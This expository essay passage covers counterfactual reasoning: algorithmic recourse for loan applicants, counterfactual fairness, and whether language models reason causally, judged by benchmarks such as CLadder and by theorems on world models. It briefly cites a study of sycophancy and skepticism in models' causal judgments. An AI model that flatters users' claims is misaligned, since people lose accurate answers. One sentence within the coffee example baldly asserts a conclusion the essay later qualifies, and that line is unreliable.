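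Large language models can write explanations of this kind for their own decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts such as film reviews. Each model then made the smallest edit it thought would change its verdict, and classified the edited text. The share of edits that changed the verdict rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to name the key evidence first made their edits look more like human reasoning, but didn't consistently make them succeed more often. This is a good reason to test such explanations instead of judging them by how sensible they sound. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) adds that the test must take place in a new conversation, because seeing its first verdict may bias the model.

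### What a raise does to savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that people want to know what to do, and that actions have effects. "Recourse" is their word for the steps that would reverse a decision. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

Income + 5 × Savings ≥ $225,000

Ella earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so her total is $200,000 and the bank refuses. If only one input changes, she needs an income of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 to be approved.

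But suppose that people like Ella save 30% of their income:

Savings = 0.3 × Income + Background

Pearl's three steps give a different answer. Ella's Background is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If we set her income to $85,000, her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar she earns adds $2.50 to her total, because 30 cents of it goes into savings, which count five times.

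So "If Ella had earned $85,000, she would have got the loan" is true in the causal model. It is false under Wachter and colleagues' definition, because her savings stay at $25,000 and her total is only $210,000.

Lewis's account gives the same answer as the causal model. In the closest world where Ella earns $85,000, an earlier small miracle gets her a better salary, and she goes on saving as she does in our world. Keeping her savings at exactly $25,000 would take a second miracle, like the one that stops Nixon's signal, and Lewis's priorities rule it out for the same reason. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling nearest-input explanations "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual". That goes a little too far, since these explanations do answer the counterfactual question about what was on the form.

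Using data on German borrowers, Karimi and colleagues also tried both methods on 50 people whom a program had classed as risky customers. The nearest-input advice took on average 39% more effort to follow with one type of program and 65% more with another. In one case, the nearest-input advice was for a man of 32 to wait until he was 38, while the causal advice was to wait a year and borrow $800 less. Few people would prefer to wait six years, though the percentages depend on how one weighs waiting against borrowing less.

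Ignoring causes can also make advice too optimistic. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. Raising income by 0.5 would be enough if spending stayed the same, but if people spend half of any extra income, the applicant needs a raise of 1, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

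A third method allows backtracking. Suppose Ella had had $30,000 in savings. An intervention replaces the savings equation and leaves her income at $75,000, as if her family had given her the money. The method in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) keeps the equation and changes its inputs. Either Ella would have earned about $91,700, or her Background would have been $7,500, or both would have been somewhat higher. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) applies the method to explaining decisions. The method suits someone who wants to know what kind of person has $30,000 in savings, but Ella would be unwise to use it to plan for a gift.

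### The second application

Advice for a rejected applicant is about the future, while a counterfactual is about a past that can't change. Karimi and colleagues treat the two alike as long as the equations stay the same. Plečko and colleagues reply that the background may change too.

Their example is a student who skips the teaching assistants' office hours and fails an exam. The student's score is

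Score = Office hours + 2 × Ability − Stress + Sleep

Office hours is 1 for a student who attends and 0 otherwise, while ability, sleep and stress each vary around an average of 0. The pass mark is 1, and the student scored 0. Pearl's method keeps ability, sleep and stress as they were, so attending would have raised the score to 1, a pass. At the resit, ability is the same but sleep and stress take new values. If we know nothing about the student except the first result, the chance of passing the resit after attending office hours is one half. So an action that would certainly have worked last time may have only an even chance of working next time.

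Even with a fixed background, we may be unable to tell which equations are right. In another of Plečko and colleagues' examples, an applicant's score depends on an action and a background value U, which is distributed symmetrically around zero. Without the action, the score is U. With it, the score is 1 + U in one model and 1 − U in the other. We can't distinguish these models by experiment, because 1 + U and 1 − U have the same distribution. But an applicant who scored 0.5 without the action would have scored 1.5 with it in the first model and still 0.5 in the second. If the pass mark is 1, the action would have made this applicant pass only in the first model. Maria's drug trial couldn't answer her question for the same reason.

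Researchers often don't know which variable causes which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose data fit two causal models equally well. In one, savings reduce debt, and in the other, debt prevents saving. The easiest advice to follow under each model fails under the other. Advice to change both savings and debt is slightly harder to follow but works under either.

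Advice that works under every candidate model doesn't always exist. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated cases where they knew the true model. When they required such advice, they could offer it to 341 people, and it worked for 251. When they relaxed the requirement, as a lender that wanted to look helpful would, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184.

The decision rule may change as well. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a program to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The program has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It might therefore advise a rejected applicant to post more code there. But if many applicants use tools that post automatically every day, activity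 on GitHub will stop being a sign of skill, and the company's next program will not use it. "If you had been more active, you would have got an interview" may be true of each applicant but useless as advice when given to all of them.

A master's degree, by contrast, makes people better programmers, so it should keep counting in their favor. König and colleagues recommend advice that would make the applicant qualified, not just change the program's decision. In their experiments, such advice remained valid after retraining in a wide range of cases, while nearest-input advice and ordinary causal advice often didn't.

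### If the applicant had been of another race

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with group a and other features x, and for any other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

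On both sides, we infer the background U from what we know about the actual person. The left side then leaves the person's group as it is, and the right side changes it.

In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a member's liking for red cars equals their aggression plus 1, while a non-member's equals their aggression. A member with an aggression of 2 then likes red cars as much as a non-member with an aggression of 3. If the insurer sets prices by liking for red cars alone, it charges them the same, although the member is the safer driver. Had the member not belonged to the group, the price would have been lower, so the pricing is unfair. Ignoring race can therefore make a decision unfair. If the insurer also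 uses race, it can subtract the 1 and charge for aggression only.

Kusner and colleagues hold constant only the things that race doesn't affect. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe their definition as keeping everything else about the person the same, which is closer to what Wachter and colleagues do. The difference matters in university admissions. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a society where girls face barriers in early education that lower their exam scores. If a female applicant had been male, her score might have been higher. A university that admits everyone above the same score may therefore be counterfactually unfair to her, even though it treats her the same as a man with her score.

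Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to the much simpler rule of approving the same proportion of each group. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any program that follows the simpler rule, there is a causal model that fits the data and under which the program is unfair. Suppose a program approves everyone whose score is above zero. The score is U in one group and −U in the other, where U is equally likely to be positive or negative. The program approves half of each group, yet everyone would have got the opposite decision had they been in the other group. Silva is right that the two rules differ, but his reply also shows how much the verdict depends on a causal model that the data can't confirm.

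That dependence is plain in a study of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) finds that race has zero effect on the score, which must be so because the assumed causal diagram has no path from race to the score. The diagram allows an effect of age, but the data only narrow its size to a range. In one group of defendants with more prior charges, being over 30 instead of under 30 would have raised the score by between 0.03 and 0.37.

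All this assumes that "if she had been of another race" describes a definite change. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt it, and they consider three views of what race is:

- Races are biological kinds. Changing someone's race then means changing certain physical features, but scientists have discredited this view.
- Races don't exist. Then there is nothing to change.
- Races are social categories that history and power have created. Then a person's race isn't a feature that we can switch while leaving the rest of society alone.

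Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may need the first view, which is the worst of the three. Kusner and colleagues had already argued in defence that researchers can run experiments on an aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that since people don't agree on what race is, they don't agree on what it is to perceive it.

That answer seems too strong. Carey and Wu proposed that a college could test for discrimination by treating women's applications as men's, and the same test would work for race. But it detects only discrimination by the person who reads the application. Counterfactual fairness also concerns what the applicant's grades would have been after a different childhood, which changing the application can't show.

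The third view doesn't make the antecedent meaningless, either, since we can suppose that Nora, the rejected Latina applicant, had been born into a different group in the same society. Kusner and colleagues say that if race is a protected feature, the mother's race should normally be one too, since it affects the child's. Nora's family might then also have had a different neighborhood, income and language. Someone has to choose how much of this to change, and when a lender is accused of discrimination, a court or legislature may be better placed to choose than a programmer.

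### Simulated people

The three-variable model of Ella's finances contains no one who could suffer. But a simulation of how a whole society would have developed might be detailed enough to contain beings who can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating them "mind crime". *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) reports the view that any simulation of the past would be such a crime, though it adds that some simulated minds may have no experiences. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) argues that simulated people would be strong candidates for having minds, because they would need lasting goals and desires to live convincing lives. This argument shows that they would have to behave as if they had minds, but not that they would feel anything. Leaving most of the people out of the simulation may not be easy either. *Replication Ethics* (2017) raises the question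 of whether one simulated person could experience company without the others being simulated too.

*Law without law* (2017) argues that running a closed simulation displays a world rather than creating it. If so, running it might add no suffering, which recalls Adams's objection that modal realism gives us no reason to prevent evils that happen in some world anyway. But even a modal realist should hesitate to run the simulation, because the computer is in our world. If anyone suffers in it, that person is our worldmate and we caused the suffering.

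## Can language models reason about counterfactuals, and do they need a causal model to do it?

Before Ella can use Pearl's method to work out what a raise would do for her loan application, somebody has to write down how income affects savings. A large language model answers counterfactual questions without anyone doing this for it. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in huge collections of text.

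Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, predicted that training of this kind could never be enough. He argued that a system that only optimises some property of its data stays on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation, where it can learn which things go together, and that no amount of data will let it work out what would happen if somebody intervened or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. He gave "What if we ban cigarettes?" as an example of a question that no learning machine could answer at the time.

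Chatbots now answer that question at length and often sensibly, so the prediction looks wrong. But the mathematical point behind Pearl's argument still holds. Nobody can answer questions about interventions without information about interventions. Language models get that information secondhand, from text in which people report experiments, give opinions about causes and discuss what would have happened if things had gone differently. A table of barometer readings and rainfall doesn't show whether moving the needle would bring rain, but a textbook does. Pearl doesn't seem to have foreseen that a system could pick all this up by learning to predict text.

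A sensible answer about cigarettes is still weak evidence of reasoning, because a language model could produce it in three ways. It might repeat text, or a pattern in text, from its training. It might write out a causal model, in its reasoning or as a program, and solve it. Or it might represent a causal model internally.

### Questions with a computed answer

The best-known test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program picks a causal diagram, a type of question and some probabilities, turns them into English and computes the right answer, which is always yes or no. A simple question of this kind might read:

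> Coffee affects whether students pass a test, and nothing else affects both coffee drinking and passing. Of the students who don't drink coffee, 40% pass. Of those who do, 70% pass. If we made a student drink coffee, would their chance of passing go up?

Language models can reason about counterfactuals, and they need a causal model to do it. If hard-working students drank more coffee and also passed more often, we would have to compare students who work equally hard to tell whether coffee helped. Counterfactual questions, on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, concern a particular case. For example, *CRAwDAD* (2025) asks whether Bob, who scored 85% after drinking coffee, would have scored less without it.

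Guessing gets about half of these questions right. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 originally scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that current reasoning models regularly score over 90%.

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores have much to do with causal reasoning. CLadder builds its questions from templates, and the templates give answers away. In questions like the one about coffee, comparing the first two probabilities is almost always enough, even when the question supplies seven. They also report that:

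- A random forest, a simple statistical method, reached 87% after training on surface features of the questions.
- Four language models that had scored between 52% and 64% all passed 94% after training on 16,000 examples, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.
- Deleting the background conditions and the description of the causal diagram cost five leading models only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. After the researchers deleted probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.
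- GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time. When the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it got the question wrong almost every time.

The result with the missing diagram is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than it seems, because if comparing two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, someone who understood causation perfectly would also compare them without the diagram. The "hard-working" result is stronger evidence, because no method of causal reasoning depends on that word. CLadder has been public since 2023, so its questions were probably in the models' training data, and some of their success probably comes from recalling its patterns.

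Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The models' scores are hard to take at face value because CounterBench states everything needed to work out the answers from given rules, which reasoning models do very well in other tests. The wording of the questions, or the way the models had to answer, may explain part of the failure.

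### Changed rules and hidden causes

In the 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models of the time familiar tasks with changed rules, such as adding in base nine, where 27 + 62 = 100. The models often did much worse under the new rules, which suggested that they had partly memorised the usual tasks.

Tests like this one leave out the first step of Pearl's method. They state all the rules, so there is no background to infer from what actually happened. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, therefore wrote short programs that contain a hidden random number. In one of them, *r* is a whole number from 2 to 8 that the language model never sees:

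- If x is above 15 and *r* is below 5, the program returns x + *r*.
- If x is above 15 and *r* is 5 or more, it returns *r* × x.
- Otherwise it returns *r* − x.

Suppose the program ran with x = 16 and returned 19. What would it have returned if x had been 10?

1. **Abduction.** Multiplying 16 by 5 or more gives at least 80, so the program must have added, and *r* is 3.
2. **Action.** Set x to 10 and leave *r* alone.
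3. **Prediction.** The program returns 3 − 10 = −7.

Vashishtha and colleagues also made a version that reveals *r*, so the model only has to do the last two steps. Strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate when *r* was hidden. On programs with loops, o4-mini gave a completely correct answer 74% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 47% and GPT-4o 4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so these scores don't show what models can do now. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) describes a reverse task, in which a model must find a change to the input that would have made a program behave in a given way, like a rejected applicant asking what would have got them the loan.

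Training on these programs helped, but how well the gains generalised depended on the method. Small models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did well on similar programs but badly on loops and arithmetic word problems. Models trained by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer, also improved on loops and word problems, though the best of them still solved only about one loop program in ten. These models had trained only on code, so their gains on word problems can't come from remembering similar questions, and they seem to have learned some of the procedure.

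### Writing the model out

Writing out the reasoning helps a lot. Among models with 32 billion parameters, an ordinary one solved 6% of the loop programs, while one trained to write long reasoning first solved 63%. When this written reasoning goes well, it follows Pearl's three steps. Vashishtha and colleagues count it as a failure when a model tries every possible value of *r*. That seems harsh, since checking seven values is a sound way to do the first step.

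In these cases Pearl is right that the answer comes from a causal model, but the question supplied that model as a program. Everyday questions don't include one. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended everyday questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. No single answer is correct, so they use GPT-5.4 to score the explanation. It breaks each answer into claims, checks whether the answer supports each causal link, and grades the answer against a list of requirements for that question.

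Of the six models Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. Common faults were skipping steps between a cause and its effect, and slipping back into assumptions that hold only in the actual world. All six drew sounder causal links on science and technology than on history and society. It's difficult to know how bad 64.6 is without scores for people. The grader also came from the same company as GPT-5.5.

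Models can also be too cautious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests whether models can classify a counterfactual claim as valid, invalid or conditional on something left unsaid. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" for 92% of the ambiguous claims, which may often be the right response, given Quine's question about Caesar in Korea. But it did well on only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

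### A causal model inside the network

A network might also use a causal model that never appears in its text. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal numbers represented the state of the board. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the model predicted the moves that would be legal there, even for boards unlike any in its training. This is very similar to Pearl's surgery, performed on a model inside the network.

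Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent which adapts well enough must have learned a causal model. Their agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on its surroundings. Someone can change the surroundings in a great many ways, and the agent is told what the change was. If the agent always makes the best decision, one can work out from its decisions the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If it does nearly as well as possible, one can work out an approximate model.

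A bet on a lamp shows how an agent's decisions can reveal its model. Suppose turning on a switch lights the lamp with probability *p*, and an agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether the lamp is lit. With probability *q*, somebody turns on the switch, and otherwise they disable the lamp. The agent knows *q* but can't see the lamp. The lamp is lit with probability *q* × *p*, so a perfect agent guesses "lit" exactly when *q* × *p* is above one half. If we raise *q* slowly from zero and the agent changes its guess when *q* passes 0.625, then 0.625 × *p* = 0.5, and *p* = 0.8. The agent couldn't have guessed perfectly at every value of *q* without somehow taking account of this value of *p*.

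The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the surroundings that affect its payoff, that the best decision depends on those surroundings, and that the agent still decides well under interventions on every relevant variable. It also excludes some rare, finely balanced cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Here the surroundings must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and their rules must never change. Suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then we can estimate *P* from the agent's choices between pairs of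 goals, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action are an exception, because they can act perfectly even if their choices reveal none of these probabilities.

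Richens and Everitt present their theorem as settling Pearl's conjecture that human-level AI needs causal models. The theorem supports that conjecture but not his pessimism about learning machines, because an agent can learn a causal model from data if the data contain enough information to identify one.

Neither theorem shows that today's language models have causal models. The theorems apply only to agents that perform reliably across a huge range of situations, and a system whose answer flips when someone deletes "hard" isn't reliable in that way, at least on CLadder. "Learned a causal model" also means only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the model, which would be true even of an enormous table listing the best choice for every situation. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses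 it to plan.

The 2024 theorem also stops at the middle rung, because it recovers only the probabilities of outcomes under interventions, which don't settle every counterfactual. In both the fair and the rigged guessing games, every intervention on your guess gives the same chance of winning, so an agent could choose perfectly in either game without knowing whether it would have won with the other guess. The 2025 theorem requires even less causal knowledge, because the agent needn't know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

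### What would the model have written?

We can also ask counterfactual questions *about* a language model. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to name a paint colour, and it writes "green". What would it have written if the customer had mentioned that the room was small?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and then software draws one at random. Suppose that mentioning the small room changes the probabilities like this:

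| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Prompt that mentions the small room | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Running the model again with the new prompt makes a new random draw, so it seems to show how the model responds to that prompt in general, not what it would have said on this occasion.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat the random draws as Pearl's background variables. In their version, the software adds a separate random number U(w) to the model's score for each word w and writes the word with the highest total:

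next word = the w with the largest score(w) + U(w)

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues use the text to infer random numbers that could have produced it, then change something and recalculate with the same numbers. In the paint example, "green" must have had the highest total. Mentioning the small room raises the scores of "green" and "blue" equally and lowers that of "red", so "green" still has the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same approach and presents this stability as an advantage because it keeps the imagined text consistent with the real one.

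But the software could instead draw words by picking one number between 0 and 100 and writing "red" below 40, "green" from 40 to 70 and "blue" above 70. Mentioning the small room moves the boundaries to 20 and 60. Since the model wrote "green", the number was between 40 and 70, and a third of that range now gives "blue".

| Method | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the Gumbel numbers fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
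| Hold the single number fixed | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Run the model again | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Both kinds of software produce the same probabilities for every prompt, so we can't determine which of the first two rows is right by testing the chatbot. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that one must specify the mechanism, and they defend theirs mainly by pointing to its long use in models of human choice.

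Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for running the model again. Computers usually calculate random-looking numbers from a starting value, such as the current time, instead of producing real randomness. If we included this calculation in our causal model, "if the customer had mentioned the small room" might get a completely different answer from "if the customer had mentioned the small room and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday", even though the day is irrelevant to the question about paint. Developers intend the draw to be random, so Beckers thinks we should model it that way.

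Beckers then applies his theory of chancy counterfactuals, which requires a model that leaves out no causes. He thinks language models meet this requirement. On this theory, an actual result carries over to the imagined situation only if all its direct causes stay the same. Every word a language model writes depends on the whole prompt, so when the prompt changes, nothing carries over and the counterfactual probabilities are those of a new run. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's, because they concern worlds that differ from the actual one only in making the antecedent true.

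Beckers still allows stability as an explicit condition for anyone who wants imagined texts that stay close to the real one. But stability gets in the way when we want to explain an output, because we are then looking for a small change to the prompt that would have made a big difference.

Beckers's argument is convincing for ordinary users, who have no access to the random draws. An engineer who recorded the starting value can run the new prompt through the same software and see exactly what that machine would have written, but most people are asking a broader question. Holding the draws fixed also helps check changes to the model itself. Ravfogel and colleagues found that an edit meant to affect only how a model handled gender also altered unrelated sentences. With fresh draws, they couldn't have separated the edit's effects on a particular sentence from chance.

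### Reasoners and what they are right about

A language model has no contact with other universes, but it can answer questions about programs that nobody had written when it was trained. This is good evidence that a reasoner can construct the answer to a counterfactual question using only a causal model and some calculation, as Pearl holds.

But whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the reasoner. Whatever a language model writes about the program with the hidden number, −7 is the right answer, and we can check it by running the program with *r* = 3 and x = 10. Richens and Everitt's agent likewise has to match the real causes in its surroundings to make good decisions. These results fit Pearl's remark from 2000 about mechanisms in the world better than the view that counterfactuals hold because of how reasoners think. The smartphone question is harder to check because we can't run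 history again without smartphones, so Wang and colleagues could check only whether an explanation was coherent and faithful to the question.

A modal realist can accept all of this, because Lewis's theory is about what makes counterfactuals true, not how people or machines work them out. He would say that "if x had been 10, the program would have returned −7" is true because a program like ours in another universe has x = 10 and returns −7. We can get that answer by running our program with x = 10, whether or not the other universe exists.
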